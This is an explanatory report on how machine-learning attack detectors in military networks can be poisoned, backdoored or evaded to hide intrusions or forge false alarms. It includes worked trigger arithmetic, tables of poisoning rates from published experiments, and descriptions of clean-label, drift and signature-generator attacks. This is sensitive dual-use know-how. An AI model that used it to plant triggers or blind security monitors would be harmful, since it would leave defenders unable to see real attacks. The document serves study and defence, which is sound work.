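# Tampering with the machine learning models that detect attacks on military systems: forged alarms, hidden intrusions and how to find them

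## Attack detectors and what it means to tamper with them

A detector is a trained model that labels network traffic, files or sensor data as an attack or as harmless. On a computer network, it is usually part of an intrusion detection system, software that monitors a network or a single machine and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Many such systems also use rules that analysts wrote by hand, each describing an attack signature, the pattern of features that identifies a known attack. A detector instead learns its signatures from past records. Somebody labels each record as attack or harmless, then runs an algorithm that finds the numbers that separate the two groups.

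An adversary who can change those records, the finished model or the software around it can cause false alarms (harmless activity reported as an attack) or missed attacks (real attacks labelled harmless). Researchers have produced both in experiments, mostly with public datasets. Little has been documented outside the laboratory, and there appears to be no public evidence so far of a hidden trigger in a fielded military detector. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes four prominent cases of data manipulation, which involved a chatbot; Wikipedia and a large image collection; a propaganda network; and a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The lack of a military case is only limited evidence that none has occurred, since an armed force that found a trigger in its own detector would have good reason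 not to disclose it.

### From a flow record to an alert

A flow record in Cisco's NetFlow format summarizes the packets of one exchange between two machines in a single line of figures, such as ports, packet and byte counts, and duration, generally without the content of the messages. One of the figures is the highest time-to-live value of any packet in the exchange. Time-to-live is a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one, so that a lost packet does not circulate forever.

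Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a small detector for such records in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. The lead author works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The model takes in 121 numbers per record and passes them through three layers of simple units, which multiply and add using around 10,500 adjustable weights. It outputs one number between 0 and 1. The system compares this number with a threshold and, if it falls on the attack side, sends an alert to an analyst or another program.

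The weights start at arbitrary values. In training, the algorithm runs labelled records through the model, measures how far each output is from its label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Norwegian team went through its training data at most 20 times. It kept a fifth of all records out of training as a test set and used a fifth of the remainder to decide when to stop. The records came from AIT-IDSv2, a public dataset of simulated attacks on a small enterprise, which includes no military traffic. It has roughly 1.9 million flows, of which about 60,000 are malicious.

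After testing, the operator deploys the model with its weights fixed. The records now arrive without labels, so when the model raises an alert, nobody yet knows whether it is correct. The detector also becomes outdated. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber Data*, a research project for the US Army, starts from the observation that the signatures of hostile actions can change with time. Operators therefore retrain on newer records, and each retraining brings in new data and labels that somebody has to trust.

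### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it learns what the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes several purposes. Some attackers want to make the model useless in general, which ordinary testing is likely to show. Others want it to be wrong about a few chosen samples. The most important case for a detector is the backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a particular feature or combination of features) is present.

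In the Norwegian dataset, the field for a flow's highest time-to-live ranges from 62 to 64. The researchers set it to 66 in a small share of the records, relabeled any malicious ones among them as harmless, and trained the detector as usual. Because 66 always appeared with the label "harmless", training produced weights that let this one value override the other 120. The researchers chose this field because an attacker can control it. A flow record is a summary written by the defender's own equipment, so an attacker can seldom edit it directly, but anyone who sends packets can set their time-to-live, which the record then includes.

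Here *x* is a clean record, *y* is its true label and *τ* is the trigger. The attacker makes poisoned pairs (*x̃*, *ỹ*), in which *x̃* is *x* with *τ* inserted and *ỹ* is the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives the same output as an unpoisoned one on every clean record and outputs *ỹ* whenever *τ* is present. A replacement trigger, such as the value 66, overwrites a feature, while an addition trigger adds something to it, such as the faint wave that Høyheim and colleagues describe adding to the bitrate. They also distinguish corrupted-label attacks like their own, in which the attacker changes the labels, from clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct. Somebody rechecking the labels of a poisoned dataset could in principle notice a corrupted-label attack, but not a clean-label one.

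Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning data. NIST also lists altering the model's parameters directly and altering the source code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea that a backdoor could arrive through a supplier. They trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever the stop signs had a particular sticker on them. They showed that a customer who outsources training or downloads a ready-made model, and checks only its accuracy on ordinary test data, would accept such a model as sound.

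### Counting the mistakes

The figures in this example are invented, but the 3% share of attacks is close to that in the Norwegian dataset. A tester runs 10,000 unmodified flow records, 300 of them attacks, through a detector. The tester then adds the trigger to each of the 300 attack records and runs them again.

| Records | Labelled attack | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 285 | 15 (missed attacks) | 300 |
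| Harmless traffic | 97 (false alarms) | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| The same attacks with the trigger added | 18 | 282 | 300 |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. Here it is (285 + 9,603) / 10,000, or 98.88%. A program that called every record harmless would reach 97% without catching any attacks, so the two kinds of mistake need separate counts. This detector misses 5% of attacks and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless records. These rates alone don't show how much an alarm is worth when attacks are far rarer than in a test set.

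Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wants, in this case 282 out of 300, or 94%. The model had already missed 15 of the attacks, or 5%, without the trigger, so the 94% should be compared with that 5%. For a backdoor meant to cause false alarms, the tester would instead add the trigger to harmless records and count how many the model labels as attacks.

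The tester could fill in the bottom row only because they knew the trigger. A buyer who does not know it can fill in only the upper two rows, and cannot tell from the resulting 98.88% whether the detector has been tampered with.

### Evasion leaves the model alone

An attacker can also get past a detector without tampering with it. In evasion, the attacker disguises an input while the detector is in use, altering a file or the timing of some traffic until the model's answer changes. This exploits a weakness left by honest training. NIST places evasion in the deployment stage and poisoning in the training stage. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the association with a trigger during training and present the trigger later.

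Experiments with stickers on stop signs show how easily people can confuse the two kinds of attack. The sticker in the BadNets experiment worked because the network had learned to respond to it in training. In the same year, another group designed sticker patterns that fooled a network trained without tampering, and Gu and colleagues pointed out the difference. Hershkovitz cites that second experiment to illustrate how a trivial trigger can activate latent poisoning, although its network had not been poisoned.

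This distinction determines where an evaluator should look. A clean, well-documented history of the data and the model does not protect against evasion. A detector that holds up well against disguised inputs may still contain a backdoor, since a tester can try thousands of disguises without finding the one combination the attacker chose. Replacing a backdoored model with one trained on sound data removes the backdoor, but a new model of the same design may be just as easy to evade.

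### Where militaries use detectors

The alerts from a network detector normally go to a security operations centre, where analysts watch the network and decide how to respond. Høyheim and colleagues argue that a military centre is exposed to tampering because good labelled data is scarce, so it may have to train its detectors on openly available data, and because it must assume an advanced adversary.

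Panoptic Junction, a machine learning platform of Army Cyber Command, is one of several systems the US Army has described in public. It studies how a network is put together and directs monitoring to its weakest points. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with an 87% success rate and that a 12-month production pilot followed. Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then the head of the command, told DefenseScoop that anything the prototype missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behaviour that could be classed as benign. She also said that one aim of the pilot was to reduce false positives. These are the Army's own assessments, and the detection rate doesn't measure how often the prototype raised false alarms. The pilot also includes malware screening, since a Cyber Command official quoted by DefenseScoop listed malware among the things the platform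 would detect.

Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's big data platform, is further along. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army news story, describes it as the main system for defensive cyber operations. Its newer AI tools identify threats for soldiers, who no longer have to search for them. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that AI agents have also begun to work on the Army's part of the defence network, with a human in the loop for all of their work.

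Other projects are tests or plans. In October 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a threat-detection platform named CANDOR with Army Cyber Command, before any production use (DARPA, 2024). Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that detect and respond to malicious activity on their own; ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports a combined value of $2.6 million for the pilot. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber defence tools for the Pentagon's network agency, wants to automate 75 to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. But he also says, in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*, that the Pentagon is not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, partly because of poisoning.

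Writing about tampering with air and missile warning describes hypothetical scenarios, and neither of the two authors discussed here reports a real case. Hershkovitz considers poisoned models that misclassify satellites, debris or missile launches, and thinks such errors would be hard to correct because there is so little independent ground truth to check space sensing against. Shaza Arif, writing in the Australian defence publication The Forge, imagines evasion attacks on radar and poisoned sonar classifiers that confuse friendly ships with hostile ones.

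Decision-support systems are one step further from the sensor. The Maven Smart System, which ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes as in use across the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, combines sensor and intelligence feeds so that users can identify targets and weigh responses. It does much more than detect, but a wrong label in one of its feeds could reach a commander as part of the combined information. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel have adopted comparable systems. It also describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as an example of what can go wrong when data sources are mixed, and does not allege sabotage.

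Protection has not caught up with all this. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) that his command was in the "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it uses.

### What an attacker gains

Hiding a real attack is the more obvious aim. If the detector labels an intruder's traffic harmless, the intruder can stay in the network, copy plans or prepare to disable systems, and the defender may assume the network is safe. Hershkovitz stresses that a manipulation can lie dormant until a crisis. A state could plant it years ahead and use it once, when a few hours of undetected attacks would matter most.

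False alarms help an attacker by using up analysts' time and hiding real intrusions among them. After enough false alarms, operators may raise the threshold or stop believing the detector, which leaves them almost as blind to attacks as a backdoor would. Where software acts on alerts without waiting for a person, a false alarm can make the defender cut off its own traffic. The stakes are higher with sensors that watch for aircraft or missiles, where Arif worries that a deliberately injected error could set off an escalation neither side intended. The likelihood of that depends on how many independent checks separate the alarm from the decision, which the scenarios seldom specify.

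Both aims are older than the neural networks now in use. Gu and colleagues note that Newsome and co-workers devised training-time attacks on Polygraph, an earlier learning-based detection system, that caused both false alarms and missed attacks. Chung and Mok found that an outsider could induce Autograph, which updated its signatures as it ran, to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic. They called this an allergy attack.

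The attacker has to place the trigger differently for each aim. To hide an intrusion, the attacker puts the trigger into the traffic they are already sending. A false alarm requires the trigger to appear in harmless activity, much of which belongs to other people. The attacker must either send harmless traffic that carries the trigger or choose a feature that the victim's own traffic already contains, as in the allergy attacks. A forged attack pattern, meaning data made to look like an attack, can also cause a false alarm without a backdoor if the attacker plants it in live input or in the warnings that defenders share with one another.

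## How a poisoned detector hides a real intrusion

A detector with a backdoor that hides intrusions has learned to classify an attack as harmless if it carries the trigger. The usual training procedure will produce this exception from a small number of planted records, so the attacker doesn't have to write it into the model.

### How training produces the exception

The simplest kind of detector multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and adds up the results. A standard function turns the sum, *s*, into a probability *p* that the record is an attack:

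*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A sum of +4 gives 98%, and a sum of −4 gives 2%. In training, the label *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless traffic. After each record, the algorithm changes the weight of feature *j* in proportion to

(*y* − *p*) · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the value of that feature in the record. The change is large when the model's answer is far from the label. It is zero for any feature whose value is zero in that record.

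Suppose an attacker takes some records of password-guessing attacks, adds a trigger that no other record contains, and labels them harmless. The detector is also learning from thousands of correctly labelled attacks, so it gives the planted records a sum of about +4 (the numbers here are invented). Their label is 0, which makes the error −0.98, almost the largest possible, and the algorithm lowers the weight of every feature they contain. The correctly labelled attacks push most of these weights back up, because they have the same features and the opposite label, but they don't affect the trigger's weight, because the trigger is zero in all of them. That weight keeps falling until the planted records fit their labels. Once it reaches −8, an attack that would have scored +4 scores −4 when it carries the trigger, and the detector classifies it as harmless with 98% confidence.

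Clean accuracy stays high for the same reason. In a record without the trigger, the weight of −8 multiplies a zero, so genuine attacks still score +4. Real detectors have several layers, and the trigger is usually an odd value of an ordinary feature, but the effect is similar. Some units in the network respond only to the odd value, and Høyheim and colleagues found that the trigger shows up as an abnormally strong path through the network. But if the trigger also appears in ordinary traffic, the detector will make mistakes that can be measured in a normal test.

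### The attacker's two goals

Let *f*₀ be the detector that clean data would have produced, *f*ₚ the poisoned one, and *x* ⊕ *τ* a record with the trigger inserted. The attacker wants both of these to hold:

Stealth: P[ *f*ₚ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) ] ≈ 1, for ordinary records *x*

Effect: P[ *f*ₚ(*x* ⊕ *τ*) = harmless ] ≈ 1, for attacks *x*

The probability in the second line is the attack success rate. The attacker controls only the planted records, *D*ₚ. The defender's own training run then picks the weights *w* that give the smallest total error ℓ on the clean records *D*₀ and the planted ones together:

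*w*\* = arg min over *w* of [ Σ ℓ(*D*₀, *w*) + Σ ℓ(*D*ₚ, *w*) ]

The two goals barely conflict as long as few ordinary records contain *τ*. A model can fit the clean records with most of its weights and the planted ones with the rest, which is why researchers often achieve both goals.

### Corrupted labels and clean labels

The password-guessing example is a corrupted-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless records, which keep their correct label. The arithmetic above suggests this should barely work. A harmless record already scores around −4, so the error is only −0.02, and each planted record moves the trigger's weight about one-fiftieth as much as a mislabeled record did.

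The attacker can make up for this with many more records, or with a trigger that makes harmless traffic look suspicious. With such a trigger, the detector at first gives the planted records a high probability of attack, which contradicts their correct label, so the error is large again. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues built triggers of this kind from connections that occur in malicious traffic and affect the features that matter most in the classification. They tested them mainly on CTU-13, a public capture of botnet traffic on a university network. Against a detector made of many small decision trees, the attack success rate reached 0.7 when they poisoned 0.1% of the training data and 0.95 when they poisoned 1%. The attack was somewhat less effective against a neural network. The F1 score on clean data, which combines the share of attacks caught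 with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by less than 0.037 on average. A defender could notice a drop of that size only by comparing the model with a copy trained on clean data, which a buyer seldom has.

The attacker may not need to supply any malicious traffic. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), the victim collects all its attack samples from trusted sources and takes only harmless traffic from outside. The attacker contributes some of that harmless traffic, correctly labelled, from devices they control. Using public captures from industrial and household devices, Chathoth and Lee found that poisoning 1% or less of the training data was enough to make the detector pass malicious traffic as harmless when it carried the trigger. Traffic from a single device could be enough to do this.

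### Triggers that somebody can send

Almost any sticker can serve as a trigger in an image, but a network trigger has to consist of packets that produce the right figures in the defender's records. In the experiments of Severi and colleagues, each record summarises all of one internal machine's connections on one port over 30 seconds. The trigger is therefore a series of connections added to that window, because the attacker cannot alter other people's traffic. The figures also depend on one another. For example, more packets mean more bytes, and particular protocols use particular ports.

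Packets copied carelessly into a capture leave traces. Chathoth and Lee describe how such packets can acknowledge data that nobody sent or reuse a port that is already busy. Wireshark, a common packet analysis program, flags both. Ordinary network faults cause the same warnings, so a defender should look for an unusual number of them rather than a single one.

Attackers who alter files face similar limits. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) use a public set of Windows programs, each with 2,381 features. An attacker can change only 17 of these without breaking the program or its file format. For Android apps, they assume the attacker has more freedom and can add any of 16,978 components, but cannot remove any.

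A reported success rate may not reflect these limits, because a researcher who edits the figures in a dataset directly can create records that no exchange of packets would produce. Such an experiment shows what a detector can learn, but not whether an attacker could send the trigger.

### How few records it takes

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports on the smallest shares of poisoned data discussed here. The group, at the defence company Thales in Germany, trained a network with five hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 units, making up to 50 passes through the training data in batches of 512 records. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated attacks with more than 80 features per flow. The group poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data and measured how often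 four types of attack then passed as harmless: botnet traffic, brute-force password guessing, and denial-of-service attacks from one machine or from many.

These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of flows. According to *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), the full dataset has 16,232,943 flows. The Thales group removed invalid records and then used 80% of the rest for training, which is at most about 13 million flows, so the counts below are upper limits.

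| Share of training data poisoned | Number of flows, at most | Attack success rate for brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 65 | not reported separately |
| 0.001% | 130 | 0.28 |
| 0.002% | 260 | 0.79 |
| 0.005% | 650 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 1.00 |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 130,000 | not reported separately |

*An Autonomous Self-Incremental Learning Approach for Detection of Cyber Attacks* (2021) puts brute-force attacks at 2.35% of the dataset, which is about 305,000 flows in the training set. These alone outnumber the 130 planted flows in the second row by more than two thousand to one. But training uses each planted flow once per pass, so 50 passes give the algorithm 6,500 occasions to adjust the weights, and few other records counteract the adjustment.

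In their abstract, Spelter and colleagues state that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough for a high attack success rate, yet the brute-force rate at that share is only 0.28. They don't explain the gap, which arises partly because the figures describe different things. The brute-force results cover one type of attack and one trigger, which the group does not identify. The 0.001% claim fits another experiment, in which they tested features one at a time and averaged the success rate over all four attack types. Timing features did best in that experiment. The total time between packets in either direction and the longest gap between any two packets both came close to the maximum success rate at the smallest shares, while packet rates needed far more poisoned data. If brute force had succeeded only 28% of the time with one of the strong timing triggers, the average could not have exceeded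 0.82 even with perfect results for the other three attacks, so the brute-force figures probably come from a weaker trigger. The 0.001% is best read as a favourable case for the attacker. A reliable brute-force backdoor needs roughly five times as many poisoned records, which is still only 650 flows in 13 million.

A rate of 0.28 would also be of little use to most intruders, because it applies to single flows and a password-guessing attack produces many. If each flow had an independent 28% chance of passing, ten flows would all pass about three times in a million attempts. At 0.79, all ten would pass about 9% of the time. The real chances are probably higher, because flows from one attack resemble each other, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden throughout an intrusion needs a rate close to 1.

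The group also poisoned features in pairs. With flow duration and the total time between forward packets (those sent by the machine that opened the connection), the success rate reached 0.8 for brute force at a poisoned share of 0.002%, and 1.0 for botnet traffic and distributed denial of service at 0.005%. Clean accuracy stayed around 0.97. The 0.8 is almost the same as the 0.79 in the table, so there is little sign that using the pair helped much for brute force. In the other pair, forward packets per second and total packets per second were weak triggers alone, but together they brought the average success rate close to 1.0 even at the smallest share.

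One possible reason is that these figures are arithmetically related. The forward rate can never exceed the total rate, and the time between forward packets can never exceed the duration of the flow. Editing them separately can produce impossible records, which a network could easily single out but an attacker could not send. The Thales group did not test its triggers as packets. It also did not state whether the poisoned records kept their true labels, so its percentages are hard to compare with the clean-label results of Severi and colleagues. The comparison is harder still because the records Severi and colleagues used cover 30-second windows instead of single flows.

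Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found errors in how the dataset's makers staged the attacks, calculated the features and assigned the labels, and showed that such errors affect published results. A few hundred false labels planted by an attacker would be hard to tell from these accidental errors.

### Backdoored detectors for PDF files, apps and botnets

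IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the TrojAI programme, which built backdoored models so that research teams could practise finding them. In four of its cyber-defence rounds, which covered three kinds of data, the evaluators made backdoored detectors by clean-label poisoning. They first chose influential features in a clean model using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's answers. They then set those features to fixed values in some of the harmless samples and trained a new model on the result.

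The PDF round, from December 2022, used 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious documents from a public collection called Contagio. The detectors were small neural networks of two to seven layers, and their only input was a list of 135 numbers describing each file, such as how many pages or embedded scripts it had. A trigger combined 3 to 30 of these numbers. The evaluators used software to check whether a valid PDF could have the numbers in each planted sample, and discarded the sample if not.

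For Android apps, they used the public Drebin dataset, which has 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012. They allowed changes only to the part of an app's manifest that lists its permissions and the hardware it needs. A developer can add an entry there without changing the app's code, so the trigger is easy to insert.

The botnet rounds of February and March 2024 were closest to network defence. The evaluators took the first 784 bytes of each session, arranged them as a 28-by-28 greyscale image, and trained image-recognition networks to separate botnet commands from traffic such as Gmail and Skype. They placed triggers only in packet contents, which kept the headers valid. In the March round they also randomized the addresses in every packet so that the models could not memorize which machines were malicious.

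These rounds show that the same procedure works for quite different inputs, and the check on PDF files partly answers the objection about impossible records. But the evaluators controlled the entire training process and could discard any poisoned model that didn't work, whereas an outside attacker can't discard a failed model and try again.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

If a detector is regularly retrained on live data, an attacker can poison it without access to the original dataset. The attacker feeds it slightly unusual data, waits until retraining has taught it to treat that data as normal, and then sends data that is a little more unusual.

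Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, worked this out for detectors that watch physical processes such as the filling of a water tank. Their detector is a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. At each moment *k* it compares its own value *ŷ* with the measured value *y* for every sensor and keeps the largest gap:

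*r*ₖ = max over sensors of | *ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ |

It raises an alert only if every gap in a short window is above a threshold *θ*, so that a brief spike does not cause a false alarm:

alert if min(*r*ₜ₋W, …, *r*ₜ) > *θ*

Suppose the threshold is 5 centimetres of water (again an invented figure). An attacker who controls the level sensor makes it report a level 4 centimetres too low, which triggers no alert. The system adds the false readings to its training data, the retrained detector treats a lower level as normal, and the attacker subtracts another 4 centimetres. If the detector adapted fully each time, the reported level would be 40 centimetres too low after ten rounds. In practice, the older, accurate readings slow the detector's adaptation, so the attacker needs more rounds. Kravchik and colleagues describe a case in which the sensor eventually reports a nearly empty tank while the real one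 overflows.

The attacker must avoid triggering alerts throughout the poisoning. The planted readings must not cause any, since the detector retrains only on data that raised none, and the shifted detector must not start flagging genuine readings. Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated the attack on synthetic and real industrial data, but they assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its retraining schedule. They justify this assumption by noting that states are often behind attacks on industrial plants.

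The same thing can happen to a network detector. In *BEBP* (2018), the attacker repeatedly adds samples that the current model accepts as normal but that lie close to the boundary with attacks. Each retraining shifts the boundary towards the attacks, and after several rounds the detector recognizes significantly fewer of them. This poisoning has no trigger and weakens the detector's ability to recognize attacks in general, so testing the detector after each retraining on a fixed set of known attacks, kept apart from the live data, has a fair chance of exposing the poisoning.

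Defenders often retrain malware detectors on the files that differ most from the earlier training data, which a separate drift detector picks out. In most of Yang and colleagues' experiments with this setup, an analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files, so a malicious file has to fool the malware detector and also look ordinary enough to stay out of those 500. An attack that worked on the malware detector sometimes did not work well on the drift detector, so two models built for different purposes are harder to fool than one. But retraining on the most unusual files also gives an attacker's odd-looking harmless files a better chance of entering the training set.

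An adversary could also try to mislead a military detector with decoys. *The Doc Ock Problem*, a blog post by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes an adversary that floods a defensive system with drone shapes and flight patterns it will never use in a real attack. The system learns to prioritize these and filters out the real attack, which looks different, as noise. The post offers no evidence that this has happened, and the company sells equipment for screening such data. Extra examples of one kind of attack don't by themselves make a detector miss another, but the mechanism is plausible if newer data displaces older data in retraining, or if operators raise the alarm threshold to cope with the flood. The adversary needs no access to the defender's systems, because the defender's own sensors record the decoys.

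### Deceiving the defender without machine learning

Attackers could make a monitored system look normal long before they could poison a detector. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. According to the control-systems analyst Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the sabotage, so neither the operators nor the automatic safeguards detected it. Because Stuxnet falsified the data sent to the monitoring system but didn't change the system's rules, it had to keep supplying false data throughout the attack. A poisoned detector, by contrast, raises no alert even when it receives the true data.

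The Syrian case is much less certain. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor that US officials later identified as a nuclear reactor, and Syria's air defences did not stop them. Aviation Week reported that autumn that Israel might have broken into the air defence network electronically. Others speculated about a hidden switch in the radars' microchips. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but has confirmed neither account. Press reports also mention ordinary jamming and the bombing of a radar station, which could be enough to explain the failure. If the microchip speculation were true, it would be the closest military parallel to a backdoor that is already in the equipment on delivery and is later activated by a signal.

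### Whether attackers can get at the data

One objection, which is partly right, is that all these experiments give the attacker access that real attackers rarely have, because militaries label their own data and do not let outsiders edit it. Severi and colleagues accept much of this. They expect security companies to grow more reluctant to use models trained by others, and they consider it hard to run a poisoning campaign against network data. They therefore chose clean-label attacks, and their results, like those of Chathoth and Lee, show that an attacker does not need to control the labels.

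The strength of the objection depends on where the data comes from. Somebody who publishes a dataset controls every label in it. Høyheim and colleagues list three ways an attacker could gain control over labels: uploading a poisoned dataset to a popular site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, hosting a false copy of a well-known dataset, and bribing or infiltrating a company that labels data for others. Malware detectors are exposed in another way, because defenders take recent samples from shared intelligence platforms where anyone can upload files.

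Data from the defender's own closed network is much harder to poison. The attack by Severi and colleagues requires the attacker to already control software inside the monitored network, which makes the planted connections, and the defender to have mistaken that software's traffic for harmless. A backdoor could still be useful if it let an attacker who had compromised one printer hide a larger intrusion later. The attacker would also need to know the network fairly well. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker 15% of the records from the capture period they used for testing, and Yang and colleagues assume that their attacker knows a tenth of the training data. Getting either from a classified network would itself be a considerable intelligence success.

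The defender's choice of features also affects how well poisoning works. When Severi and colleagues replaced the usual totals and counts with features that a second neural network learned by compressing the raw connections, the attack success rate at 1% poisoning fell to about 0.07. It rose to 0.63 only when they poisoned 10% of the data, far more than most attackers could insert unnoticed.

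## How forged attack patterns produce false alarms

An attacker can make a detector report attacks that are not happening by changing what it learns, or by feeding an unaltered detector data that looks like an attack. Researchers appear to have tested forged alarms far less than missed attacks. Severi, Spelter, Chathoth and their co-authors all taught detectors to pass attacks as harmless, and the most detailed experiments on causing false alarms discussed here date from 2006. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list flooding a system with false positives among the goals of today's attackers, but their paper, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, surveys threats and does not test them.

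A false alarm also draws attention, because somebody has to look at it. That makes it less useful to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, which may partly explain why researchers have studied such attacks less.

### Fooling a system that writes its own signatures

In the mid-2000s, several research groups built systems that wrote attack signatures automatically, because analysts could not keep up with worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). One of these systems, Polygraph, compared a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of harmless traffic to find short byte strings typical of the suspicious pool. The suspicious traffic often came from a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate users, where any incoming traffic counts as suspicious.

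Anyone who can send packets to the honeypot can add to the training data. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that exploits this by sending a fake flow alongside each real copy of itself. The fake flow does not have to break into anything, so the attacker can fill it with almost any content.

For one of its three types of signature, Polygraph gives each string *t* a score:

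λ(*t*) = log [ P(*t* | suspicious flow) / P(*t* | harmless flow) ]

The detector adds up the scores of all the strings it finds in a new flow and reports a worm if the total is above a threshold *θ*. Perdisci and colleagues put pieces of ordinary web traffic into the fake flows. One example is "shockwave-flash", which appeared in 11.9% of the web requests they sampled. It has 15 characters and yields seven overlapping pieces of nine characters each. If every fake flow contains all seven, each piece occurs in half of the suspicious pool and scores about log(0.5/0.119), or 1.4 with natural logarithms. An innocent request containing "shockwave-flash" has all seven pieces, which add about 10 to its total. The bytes that the worm needs to work occur in half of the suspicious pool and in 0.007% of harmless flows, so they score about 8.9. By this rough calculation, the innocent request scores higher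 than the worm's essential bytes.

No threshold then works well. With a threshold low enough to catch the worm, the signature also matches innocent requests containing such strings, which Perdisci and colleagues put at 5 to 20% of normal traffic, and with one high enough to spare those requests, it misses nearly every copy of the worm. Against Polygraph's other two types of signature, the fakes mainly caused missed attacks, because the system picked up random bytes that one copy of the worm shared only with its own fake.

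The group tested the attack with a simulated worm and real web requests captured on an academic network in late 2004. It had to write its own version of Polygraph because the software was not public. Ten copies of the worm, each with one fake flow, were enough to make the signature useless, even though each fake carried only a random two-thirds of the pieces. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, but carefully designed noise defeated it at 50%.

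The same year, *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described the allergy attacks mentioned earlier, which aim mainly to make such a system block legitimate traffic on the network it protects. An obvious defence is to check every new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match too much of it. In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that this check fails if normal traffic has certain characteristics common in practice, and devised two attacks that it cannot stop.

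A stored sample of harmless traffic gives limited protection because it cannot include traffic that starts after it was collected, and any tolerance for mistakes leaves room for an attack on a small service. Perdisci and colleagues let two of Polygraph's signature types match up to 1% of the harmless pool while the system grouped similar flows. With 100,459 flows in the pool, a signature could match about 1,000 of them and still pass, and those might be every request to one little-used server. Chung and Mok proposed measuring the damage with a metric based on PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, rather than relying only on a count of blocked requests.

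An analyst could read Polygraph's signatures, and seven overlapping fragments of one ordinary string would look odd to anyone who checked the list before using it. A neural network's weights contain no such list, so the same kind of manipulation is harder to see.

### Harmless records labelled as attacks

Smith and Ingram describe changing a label from harmless to malicious as a common poisoning technique. How much it achieves depends on how many similar records keep their correct label. Suppose a group of training records look alike to the detector and a share *q* of them carry the label "attack". The usual training procedure chooses the probability *p* that minimizes the average error on this group:

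−[ *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*) ]

The detector's training loss is lowest when the probability it predicts equals the share of records labeled as attacks. If the attacker relabels 30% of the harmless records for one kind of traffic as attacks, the detector learns to give all such traffic a 30% probability of being an attack. With a threshold of 50% it raises no alarm, but with a threshold of 20% it raises one every time. Operators who lower the threshold to catch more attacks therefore make this kind of poisoning easier.

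Relabelling records at random across a large dataset achieves little, because correctly labelled records still outnumber false ones in every kind of traffic. An attacker does better by targeting one distinctive kind, such as a backup server's nightly transfers. If the dataset contains 1,000 such flows, adding 1,000 lookalikes labelled as attacks raises the model's estimated probability that such a flow is an attack to 50%, and adding 250 raises it to 20%. In a training set of 13 million flows, like the one in the Thales experiments, 1,000 flows are less than 0.01% of the data.

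The attacker needs control over some labels, as in the corrupted-label attacks that hide intrusions. If an intrusion detection system produces the labels automatically, the attacker may only need to send traffic that the system flags. The poisoning leaves near-identical records with opposite labels in the training data and later causes a run of false alarms about one service.

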